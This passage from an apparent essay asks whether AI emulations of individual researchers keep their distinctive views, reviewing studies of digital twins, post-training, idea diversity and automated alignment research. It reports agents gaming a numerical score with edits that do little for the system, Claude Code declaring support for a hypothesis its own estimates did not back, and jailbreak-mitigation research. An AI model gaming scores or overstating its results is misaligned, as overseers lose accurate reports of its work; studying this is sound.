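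The emulations did recover a little real information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues scored the Megastudy predictions against the wrong people, by shuffling identities 10,000 times, the variance explained fell from 4.4 percent to at most 0.04 percent. Predictions improved with more information about each person. GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 percent of the variance with no description of the person, 2.2 percent with demographic facts such as age and party, and 4.4 percent with the full record of earlier surveys. Several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained only 2.2 to 3.4 percent with the same data. Nobody has published this comparison for the strongest models of late 2026.

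The average answer beat the emulations on all four datasets. Its strength as a baseline explains how simulated respondents got their good reputation. In the original Twin-2K-500 evaluation, the emulations did nearly as well as people do when they try to reproduce their own earlier answers. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test and found that the emulations reached 89.0 percent of this human standard, while the average answer reached 92.6 percent.

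To estimate roughly how much the records contained, Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula, a ridge regression, to them. It explained 9.0 percent of the variance in the Megastudy and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did. The comparison favors the regression, because it also learned from other people's answers to the target question. Still, the result indicates that the records held more about each person than the language models extracted.

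### More varied answers with less of the person in them

Emulated respondents usually resemble each other too much. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's answers to a typical question had only 63 percent of the spread of the human answers. Fine-tuning the model on real people's answers raised the spread to 93 percent, but reduced the question-specific signal it recovered from 4.31 percentage points of the variance to 1.71. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning reduced that signal from 5.67 points to 0.52.

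The fine-tuned models had learned that people differ, but not how any given person differs. Anyone who judges a set of emulated researchers by how varied their proposals are could miss this failure, because a thousand emulations might disagree as much as a thousand real researchers do even if none of them reproduced the opinions of the researcher it was meant to emulate.

Fine-tuning can also make an emulation look good when tested on its training material, even if it does poorly on new material. One version of the small model in SocSci210 explained 7.6 percent of the variance in deviations in the studies it had trained on, but only 0.7 percent in new ones. An ordinary model without this training explained 1.8 percent in the new studies. An emulation of Holm with the same problem would answer the questions in her essays convincingly, but its answers to other questions would reflect nothing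 distinctive about her.

The Megastudy data come from *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, *Science Advances*, September 2026), so the two papers are not independent evidence. Peng and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They compared 1,784 people with emulations of them, each given that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across people, the correlation between real and emulated answers averaged about 0.20.

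They also compared the emulations with the same model answering without any personal data. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible answers, the emulations differed from the generic model by 0.175 on average and from the people they imitated by 0.252. Noise in the human answers accounts for some of this gap, but the comparison is still the most direct measurement of reversion so far. The emulations differed even less, by 0.132, from versions given only a person's demographics.

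Accuracy tended to be higher for people with moderate political views. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with personality. Four older models were given people's Facebook posts and asked to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, their answers often stayed near the middle of the scale, or were accurate at one end and inaccurate at the other.

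Longer samples of a person's posts did not reliably reduce the error. But given only the person's trait scores, GPT-4 could often give suitable answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. So at least part of the error came from inferring the trait from ordinary writing. If the same is true of research opinions, a page on which Holm states her basic premises may help an emulation more than a large archive of her emails.

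### Alexey Turchin's emulation of himself

The self-emulation in Turchin and Sitelew is closer to the case of an emulated researcher. Turchin built it in 2024 with about a month of work. His file of facts about himself contained about 300,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), and a second file, mostly fifteen years of diaries, contained about 800,000. He estimated that the emulation got about 70 percent of the facts of his life right, captured 20 percent of his manner, and was near zero on brilliant insights.

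These are one man's ratings of his own copy, and the models are two years old. Turchin also warns that people who keep judging such a chatbot may begin to learn from it, which would improve the match by changing the person. The order of the three scores is still easy to believe, because the facts were in the files and he could add more whenever the emulation made a mistake, but he couldn't add insights he hadn't had yet.

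Turchin and Sitelew list the ways the emulation failed. In *banalization*, it presented a less sophisticated version of Turchin. In *chadification*, it made him more aggressive and vulgar than he is, and even invented memories of vulgar acts. Turchin attributes this to stereotypes about men of his age and nationality, which outweighed the details in his files.

Banalization is close to reversion as discussed so far, because the output moves toward what anybody might say. Chadification moves the output toward a stereotype of a group, which may be far from the consensus of any field. Peng and colleagues measured a milder form of this when they found that their emulations stayed close to versions given only demographic information. An emulation of a contrarian researcher might likewise act out what people expect of contrarians. It would be rude about the mainstream and very confident, but would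 lack the researcher's reasons.

A third failure could matter more for research. On complex questions, the emulation tended to drop the character and answer like an ordinary AI assistant, with knowledge Turchin doesn't have. If newer models still do this, an emulated researcher would be most likely to answer like the generic model on the hardest problems.

Turchin tested the emulation for insights by asking it for an interesting tweet. Most of the results were dull, which he could confirm by posting them and getting no response. Even if other people judge an idea to be good and new, he argues, that doesn't show it is the kind of idea *he* would have had. Nor does an idea that extends a person's past work have to be one that person would have had. He imagines an emulated Einstein who offers a "super-general relativity theory", when the real Einstein's next idea would probably have surprised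 everybody.

In one partial exception, the emulation explained how Turchin's interest in transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, grew out of events in his kindergarten. He had never thought of this explanation but found it logical. All the material was in his files, so the emulation was making an inference from personal data, which is consistent with the argument that emulations revert to consensus.

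### Post-training and the missing Gwern

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern writes that GPT-3 seemed to understand "Gwern" better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, even though the newer model is about a hundred times larger, far more intelligent, and has access to millions more tokens of his writing. He adds that putting 100,000 tokens of his work into a chatbot's prompt doesn't make it write like him.

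Gwern mainly blames post-training. A language model first learns to predict text of every kind, which produces a *base model*. Developers then post-train it to be a helpful assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Gwern thinks this pushes the model toward whatever offends the fewest raters and largely ignores how much people's preferences differ. He bases his comparison on his impressions rather than an experiment. He says another possible cause is that companies such as OpenAI deliberately stop their chatbots from imitating named writers. He has also founded a startup to build the alternative he recommends.

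Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) test part of his diagnosis on a much larger scale in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability various open models gave to those responses. In almost every direct comparison, the post-trained model predicted people worse than its base model. The average decline was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

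These effects are small, but they have grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. This fits Gwern's complaint that more capable chatbots can be worse imitators.

Returning to a base model might not restore what is distinctive about Gwern, however. Binz and colleagues also gave the models information about each participant, including age, education and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. This made almost no difference to how well either base or post-trained models predicted that person's behaviour. These details contain much less information than Gwern's essays, and the tasks included deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. Still, the result suggests that predicting one person is a separate skill from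 predicting people in general, and that post-training isn't the only obstacle to it.

Further training can help with the first skill. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, was 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting people's behaviour on new tasks. But when Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the base model for emulating individuals, it did worse than GPT-4.1.

Gwern also has a theory of what goes wrong in fine-tuning. He thinks a model trained on a document memorises it along a few narrow paths. If a later question doesn't match one of them, the model gives the answer it would have given before fine-tuning. That would make the reversion systematic, so more runs wouldn't fix it. He suggests having the model rewrite the documents in many forms and work out how they connect, so that more questions match what it has learned.

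His other remedy is to question the person instead of relying on whatever they happen to have written. The system should write several answers the person might give to each possible question, then ask the questions whose answers are hardest to predict. Gwern has tried this with an interviewing prompt and found the questions so demanding that he often needed a break afterwards. He thinks a dozen answers could reveal more about his beliefs than a lot more text would.

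This hope rests on his view that individual differences are fairly simple and that a few kilobits of the right data might describe someone's personality and values. The survey results are discouraging. The regression on Twin-2K-500 had far more than a few kilobits per person, as well as other people's answers, and it explained about a quarter of the stable variance. A better method might explain more with the same records, and nobody chose those 500 questions to reveal as much as possible. But much of the difference between participants seems to have been in views that their other answers didn't reveal.

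### The imitation of Daniel Dennett

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes the best-known emulation of a thinker. With Daniel Dennett's permission, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as free will, God and animal suffering, and had the model answer each one four times, keeping every answer regardless of quality. People then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

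Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his real answer 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing and the 80 percent or more that Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected. Readers of a philosophy blog scored 48 percent, and people recruited online, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, scored 24 percent. The experts would have got the same score by recognising the real answer on 39 percent of the questions and guessing on the rest.

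This was impressive for a 2020 model, but it is weak evidence of how much the model kept of Dennett's difference from other philosophers. Some of the experts' success had nothing to do with philosophy. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, where Dennett had written "Dave" and "Jerry" and the model had mostly used surnames. A model with the same opinions would have scored better if it had got the names right.

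Asked whether people have free will, Dennett replied that asking for reasons and weighing them already shows that they do. Eight experts correctly identified this answer as his, but eleven mistakenly chose one from the model, which began by distinguishing types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Schwitzgebel and colleagues call this a standard talking point of compatibilists, who believe that free will can exist even if physical laws determine everything people do. The model's answer sounded right because Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, but any textbook on the subject would include it.

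Only five experts picked Dennett's own answer to whether a robot could have beliefs. He had written that today's smart machines don't have beliefs because they can't act on them. Eleven picked the model's answer that some robots perhaps already do, making it the most popular. Dennett's reply seemed to conflict with his early work, which readers could take as generous about machine beliefs, so the model's answer was closer to his books than his own was. He later wished he had added a sentence to explain himself.

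Recognition tests therefore favour an emulation that repeats a contrarian's familiar positions over the real person saying something unexpected. If Holm's colleagues had to identify her view, many would probably choose a gibe at human raters followed by a plan for a translator over what she actually thinks, which is that the private shorthand is harmless.

The experiment also had no generic baseline, so it can't show how much the fine-tuning added to what GPT-3 already knew about a famous philosopher. The questions covered themes on which Dennett had written for decades, yet the model still sometimes went badly wrong. One of its answers compared treating animals humanely to treating a stone well. Experts rated this answer as nothing like Dennett, while people who didn't know his work found it at least a little like a real philosopher. Schwitzgebel and colleagues concluded that the model did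 not reliably represent Dennett's views, and warned that students might mistake its answers for his.

### From survey respondents to researchers

The survey figure of about a tenth is probably too low for questions close to what Holm has written, because a researcher's published work is much more relevant to research questions than personality scores are to most survey questions. The survey emulations did best on policy opinions, where a person's record contained related attitudes, and Holm's essays should be at least as relevant to many alignment questions.

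A survey-based estimate of how much survives may well be too high for questions like the one about the private shorthand. A survey respondent picks from perhaps seven points on a scale, and small differences count. A researcher chooses among a huge number of possible approaches, and the one Holm would choose may be one the model would hardly ever suggest. Surveys also ask for opinions people already have or can form in a few seconds, whereas Holm would form her view of the shorthand only after spending a month on it.

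Some evidence exists about emulated experts, but it doesn't cover how each one deviates from the others. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) simulated more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science who had answered a survey about whether science describes the world as it really is. Each simulated expert received the background and beliefs of a real one. On average, the simulated group's answers were within a few percent of the real group's, but its members held more coherent positions than the humans.

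This extra coherence could be a problem for emulating contrarians. Real experts hold some views that don't fit their general philosophy, perhaps because of an awkward experiment or an argument they once lost. An emulation that derives every view from that philosophy would leave out these exceptions. Dennett's answer about robots may be an example.

*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a benchmark for emulated scientists that covers 200 researchers from many fields, with 30 to 60 publications for each. Each researcher has eight factual questions, about whether they have worked on a given concept, and eight questions about style. A good search engine could answer many of the factual questions, and an emulation is least likely to lose the topics a scientist usually works on.

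### A test for emulated researchers

Testing how much of a person's difference survives emulation would require questions on which that person disagrees with the field. Someone could put 100 unpublished questions to Holm and 30 of her colleagues, then keep the 40 on which her answer is furthest from theirs. The questions should be unpublished because a model may have seen the answers to published ones. Peng and colleagues found that their emulations showed a strong *default effect*, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment that the models had probably read about, but not in an unpublished one.

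The testers would keep Holm's answers out of the emulation's data, along with anything else in which she discusses those questions. They would ask her the questions again a month later, without showing her her first answers. Her consistency between the two rounds limits how closely an emulation can be expected to match her. Her second answers are also fairer to score against. Choosing the questions with the largest deviations tends to include some where her first answer was unusual even for her, and those deviations will shrink when she answers again.

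The bottom of the scale requires two comparisons: the generic model with no data about any person, and the same model with data from a different heterodox researcher, such as Varga. The second comparison detects caricature, because if a model has only learned to sound contrarian, its answers will match Holm's about as often when it is imitating Varga as when it is imitating Holm.

Some invented results show how to read such a test.

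| Who answers | Questions on which Holm's deviation appears |
|---|---|
| Holm, a month later | 32 of 40 |
| Emulation of Holm | 10 of 40 |
| Emulation of Varga | 5 of 40 |
| Generic model | 4 of 40 |

The emulation's raw retention is 25 percent. But five of its ten matches would probably have turned up with the wrong person's data, and even Holm reaches only 32. The share of her reproducible deviations that the emulation owes to her own data is

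(10 − 5) / (32 − 5) ≈ 0.19.

With 40 questions, this difference could easily be luck. The gap between ten matches and five is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of almost 9 points. Ten researchers with 40 questions each would reduce the standard error to under 3 points, if the questions are roughly independent.

Before anyone compares the answers, an editor or another model should also rewrite them all in the same plain style, so that judges go by content and not by cues like Dennett's "Dave" and "Jerry." The testers should run each emulation many times per question, to distinguish random from systematic reversion, and count the deviations it invents on questions where she agrees with the field.

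The main weakness of this design is that nobody can spend a month on each of 40 questions, so it would measure Holm's first reactions, which may be easier to predict than her conclusions. An alternative is to use work she was going to do anyway. Whenever she publishes on a new problem, the testers give the problem alone to an emulation whose training and personal data end before she began working on it, and check whether it proposes her approach. There would be no second answer to set the ceiling, and even a productive researcher might supply only a few questions a year, but they would be the kind of question the emulation is meant to answer.

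## Do ordinary AI researchers already supply unorthodox ideas?

An emulation that always reverts to consensus does what the underlying generic model would have done. If generic models already produce plenty of unorthodox ideas, a field may get the variety it needs even if it fails to emulate Holm. So far, these models seem to vary their methods quite a lot but their questions very little. Their clearest departures from expert opinion have come on problems where a machine can check the answer.

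### Ideas that stay near the starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. For each idea, they gave five related papers to one of five language models, using one of five agent frameworks, programs that lead a model through the steps of research. The simplest framework was a single prompt, and the other four could search for more papers. All five included an instruction to be novel.

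Tang and Yang compared the ideas using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Texts about similar things get arrows that point in similar directions. The *cosine distance* between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. *Breadth* is the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same research area. *Exploration distance* is how far an idea lies from the average of its five starting papers.

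| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The breadth gap is only 7.5 percent, and the design probably exaggerates it. An idea built from five papers tends to fall near their midpoint, and the midpoints of such groups differ less from one another than single papers do. The distance gap is larger, at about 21 percent, but the human papers in that comparison only had to cite one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing. The keyword figure is a poor measure of unorthodoxy, because an idea that nobody else takes up the next year would score badly on it.

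The differences between frameworks are more informative. Agent Laboratory, which prompts for ideas "unlike anything seen before", reached a distance of 0.382, not far from the human figure, while the single prompt reached 0.265. But Agent Laboratory's ideas also had the lowest breadth, at 0.541. The instruction moved the ideas away from the starting papers, but many of them apparently ended up similar to one another.

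OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the only strong model among the five, explored the most narrowly, with a breadth of 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. However, the papers most similar to its ideas had about as many citations as the human follow-up papers, which wasn't true of the four small models. GPT-5.4 may have chosen better ideas within a smaller region, but one model can't establish a trend, and stronger models have come out since.

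Tang and Yang also had a language model separate each idea into a research question and its methods. About 90 percent of the ideas used a method that didn't appear in the starting papers, but only 10.5 percent had a new research question. Most human breakthroughs also answer an existing question, so this is a smaller shortcoming than it seems. But on the private shorthand, Holm deviates from consensus over which question to study, and the agents seldom deviated in that way.

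### Twelve models, three or four ideas

Fazelpour and colleagues simulated a single AI adviser, but a field could seek more variety by asking several companies' models. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested how much this helps. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the text of 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 biology papers. Each model proposed a new hypothesis to extend each paper, ten times.

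They counted the ideas with the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains from how similar the items are. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10.

| Source of the ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

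Asking nine more models therefore added less than one distinct idea. The test had no human participants, so we don't know whether ten specialists would have done better with the same paper. The prompt also asked for a hypothesis based on a gap that the paper identified, which makes similar answers more likely. Several of the models were small, and many ran at low reasoning effort.

The count also depends on embeddings, which can make different ideas look alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* traces part of the original Hivemind result to a weak comparison. The original study compared answers to the same question with answers to different questions, whose median similarity was about 0.11. Almost any two answers to the same question, from people or machines, would be more similar than that. According to Parikh's (2026) summary in *The One-Word Census*, a stricter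 comparison still found some convergence, but 20 to 32 percent of pairs of genuinely different answers passed the original study's threshold for near-identical answers.

Parikh avoids embeddings by asking models for one word and matching it exactly. The 105 models said "oak" 95 percent of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46 percent of the time when asked for any word at all. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that had human data. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice. For example, 91 percent of the condiments they named other than ketchup were mustard. If research ideas follow the same pattern, a model told to avoid the consensus will often give the field's second most popular idea.

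Naming a tree isn't research, and the task doesn't call for a rare one. Unusual answers were also sometimes wrong. Microsoft's Phi-4, which gave the most unusual answers, listed "barometer" as a kind of weather.

Many unorthodox ideas begin with a surprising result, as Warren's did, rather than with a request for a new hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues cite a test of more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the records and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26 percent of cases. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with 73 social scientists and found that the models were more likely to change their theories to fit new evidence. This seems to conflict with the first result, but the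 researchers had supplied the evidence and asked for a revised explanation, whereas in a laboratory somebody first has to notice that a result is odd.

### Different methods for the same question

The best evidence that AI researchers don't all work alike comes from social science. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each.

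Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates from different statistical models, Codex produced 359, and 20 randomly chosen human teams produced 342. The researchers recorded 174 choices behind each model, such as which countries to include, and no agent's model matched any human model on all of them. A typical pair of Claude Code's models shared about 45 percent of these choices, the same as a typical pair of human models. A typical pair of Codex's models shared 70 percent, so Codex's models were less varied than the human teams', even though it tried about as many. Both agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human ones.

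So language models don't always settle on one approach. But the researchers supplied the question, the hypothesis and the data, and the agents varied only how they tested the hypothesis. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that AI ideas contain many new methods and few new questions.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried giving the agents a belief, which is close to what a simple emulation prompt does. The prompt told each agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. In the human data, teams with anti-immigration views had an average estimate of −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. The agents' average barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007. They changed some of their methods, but not in the direction that separated anti-immigration researchers from neutral ones. The comparison of methods covers only eight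 choices, so it could easily miss a modest resemblance. Still, the result suggests that telling a model what Holm believes won't make it work as she does.

A blunter instruction had a bigger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it declared support in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. The share of its estimates that clearly supported the hypothesis rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 percent. Codex's conclusions hardly changed under the same instruction. An agent told to be a contrarian might similarly announce a contrarian conclusion that its own analysis doesn't support.

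### Proofs that contradicted expert expectation

In autumn 2026, AI systems departed from expert opinion on two famous questions. One asks how fast a computer can multiply two *n* by *n* matrices (tables of numbers). The ordinary method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The faster method, published in October, moved the exponent in the direction everyone expected, but the proof that no method can do better was a surprise.

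The other question is about ordinary multiplication of very long numbers. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) discusses AI-generated algorithms from OpenAI that need slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps to multiply numbers with *n* digits. The mathematician David Harvey, who helped find an *n* log *n* method in 2019, wrote in an October 2026 note that people had widely believed *n* log *n* to be the best possible.

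A system can depart from consensus when it writes proofs, because a proof is valid if every step follows, however few people expected the conclusion. Programs such as Lean can check the steps automatically, so the system can make thousands of conventional attempts and lose only computing time. If an unpopular but correct argument turns up once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is a more than 99 percent chance that it will appear at least once in 50,000 attempts, and the checker will identify it. A person who needed 20 minutes to judge each attempt would need about eight years of full-time work to judge them all.

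When developers train a model by rewarding valid proofs, it gets the same reward for a surprising theorem as for an expected one, whereas human raters may mark down a strange idea.

These results show that generic models can be very unorthodox without data about any particular researcher. But the results answered questions that people had been asking for decades, so no contrarian was needed to show that a problem like the exponent of matrix multiplication mattered.

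A numerical score gives weaker protection than a proof. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed agents that repeatedly edited code for training or prompting small language models and kept the edits that improved a score. Over 500 rounds, the agents still changed different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent. By round 300, the gains on the score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. The agents kept returning to kinds of edit that reliably raised the score, even when those edits did little for the underlying system.

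Some problems in alignment research have good scores, but many don't. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof checker responds within seconds, while a laboratory may need months to make a new material and then has to interpret the result. Tests for familiar alignment failures, such as giving in to a user's false belief, are relatively quick. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that new failures may have no test. Without one, an automated researcher has no score to improve. Holm's claim that the private shorthand is harmless presents this problem. Before anyone could score the claim, the field would have to agree on what harm would look like, which is a large part of what she and her colleagues disagree about.

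### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Two Anthropic studies tested generic models on alignment problems that can be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with help from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

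Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies succeeded in several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method, which Wen and colleagues call alien, kept only the training examples whose weak labels agreed with how the strong model itself grouped similar texts, and it scored 0.75.

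Each copy had started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools for looking inside a model or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine copies got no suggestions and soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, this team made much less progress than the first, though it still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. So on a problem with a clear score, copies of a generic model could be very useful even when they converged on similar approaches.

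Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. This is plausible when good ideas score higher than bad ones. But when Wen and colleagues applied one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They think they may have implemented it poorly, and they tried only one idea.

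In the later study, Chen and colleagues set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten alignment failures. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of them, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the 28 researchers could not.

The agents' methods were mostly uniform. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. For power seeking, 95 percent trained it to prefer one kind of answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this uniformity to the dominant approach in the literature on each failure. Human researchers read the same literature, and the best human and automated methods for reducing deception shared the central idea of training the model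 to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether different human ideas could stop the agents from converging on similar methods. They ran 21 teams on the problem of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help: seven teams had no human idea, seven shared one within the team, and seven started each agent with a different one. To measure variety, they sorted the proposed methods into eight families and calculated the entropy in bits. Raising 2 to this number gives the effective number of equally common families.

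| | Bits | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|
| Five different ideas, early in the run | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| One shared idea, early in the run | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| All three team types, second half of the run | about 0.4 | 1.3 |

The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The teams with no human idea finished with the highest average score, but the difference was within the margin of error.

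The April study found that different starting points helped a lot, while the later one found that they soon stopped mattering. The two studies used different problems and models, and the later instructions explicitly let an agent abandon its starting idea if another clearly worked better. The later study is probably the better guide to whether a starting point is enough, because it used seven teams of each type and the April study used one per condition. Its result is a bad sign for emulations that rely on a prompt. Holm's essays also give a model a different starting point, but after 20 experiments and some shared results, the model may be doing what every other copy does.

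Generic models can also depart from their usual approaches when forced to. In two further runs, another language model rejected every proposal it judged predictable. On a scale of 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. In separate test conversations, the new power-seeking method worked much better than the ordinary one, but the new sycophancy method was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. Such a filter isn't based on Holm's views, but it takes few resources, and an emulation of her should have to outperform a generic model that uses one.

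### When ten copies agree

Sameness causes a further problem when people treat agreement as evidence. Suppose *n* advisers estimate the same quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their estimates then reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging this many independent advisers would:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

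| Correlation between errors | Effective number from 10 advisers | Effective number from 1,000 advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.7, the last 990 advisers add almost nothing. The formula uses the correlation between errors, but Bisht and colleagues measured the similarity between texts, and two advisers can write very differently and still make the same mistake. Human experts also make correlated errors, since they read the same papers and often had the same teachers, so the practical question is whether the correlation is higher for models.

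The study by Li and colleagues suggests that pooling predictions sometimes helps people more than it helps models. Social scientists and models predicted which features of academic papers are associated with discussing racial or gender inequality, and were scored from −1 (completely wrong) to 1 (perfect). For race, the average person scored 0.411 and the average model 0.416. Pooling raised the human score to 0.584, but the model score only to 0.475. People kept this advantage when the groups were the same size. For gender, pooling raised the human score from 0.578 to 0.731 and the model score from 0.624 to 0.693, though the difference between the pooled scores could be due to chance.

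On a harder task, predicting how pairs of features work together in discussions of race, the average model was far better than the average person. The pooled models also stayed ahead of the pooled people, by 0.528 to 0.348, although this gap too could be chance. So models can predict better than people and still improve less when pooled. Copies of a single model would probably improve even less than these 25 different models did.

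Counting votes from such copies can make people far too confident. Suppose we have no opinion on whether the field should start by building a translator for the private shorthand, and ten advisers, each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, all say it should. If the advisers are independent, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. If they are copies that always answer alike, the odds are only 7 to 3, the same as for one adviser.

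A contrarian's name makes this worse, because people rightly give extra weight to a critic's agreement with the field. Suppose Holm would endorse the translator 60 percent of the time if it were the right first step, and only 15 percent of the time if it weren't. Her endorsement would multiply the odds in favour by four, raising a probability of 50 percent to 80. An emulation that always returns the consensus would endorse the translator either way, so its endorsement should leave the probability at 50. Someone who took the emulation's answer for Holm's would still move to 80. With emulations of three such critics, all reverting to consensus, the same person would reach 98 percent, even though nobody had consulted the critics themselves.

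The emulation's disagreement with the field is more informative than its agreement. Suppose it follows Holm a tenth of the time and otherwise returns the consensus, which endorses the translator. It then endorses the translator with a probability of 96 percent if the translator is the right first step and 91.5 percent if it isn't, so an endorsement is almost no evidence that the translator is right. But the emulation rejects the translator only when it is following Holm. The probability of a rejection is 4 percent if the translator is right and 8.5 percent if it is wrong, a ratio of about 2.1, the same as for a rejection from Holm herself. This depends on the emulation never inventing disagreements of its own. A user who can rule that out should look closely at the emulation's disagreements with the field and mostly ignore its agreement.

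## Can a simulated dissenter do the work of a sincere one?

Suppose the emulation of Holm doesn't revert on the subjects she has written about. It objects whenever a colleague proposes approval training, and it gives her reasons. Researchers can then hear her known objections whenever they want, but from a system that is performing them. Whether that is a good substitute depends on what a dissenter does for the people who disagree with her.

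### Mill on hearing the other side

The classic argument for sincere opponents is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill says that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that. He argues that people must hear the opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers, with the refutations attached.

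Mill combines three reasons here, and an emulation does better on some than on others. First, a believer knows the most persuasive form of the view, which an opponent's summary tends to leave out. An emulation with all of Holm's essays might do well on this. Second, people who want to win keep looking for new arguments after the old ones fail. A language model will write as many arguments as a user requests, but somebody has to keep requesting them. Third, the listener has to feel the full force of the difficulty. Mill complains that teachers and learners fall asleep at their post once there is no enemy in the field. How much pressure listeners feel depends partly on what they think of the speaker, so an emulation could get every argument right and still put no pressure on them.

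Mill thought that people could argue usefully for a view they didn't hold. If an important truth has no opponents, he wants people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against a view, whether or not they agree with it. The Catholic Church created the office in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and Mill mentions it with approval. He also hoped that teachers would find a device to make objections as vivid to learners as if a real champion were pressing them. An emulated dissenter is roughly such a device, though Mill regarded such devices as a substitute for real opponents, whom he thought better.

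### The same words from a believer and a role-player

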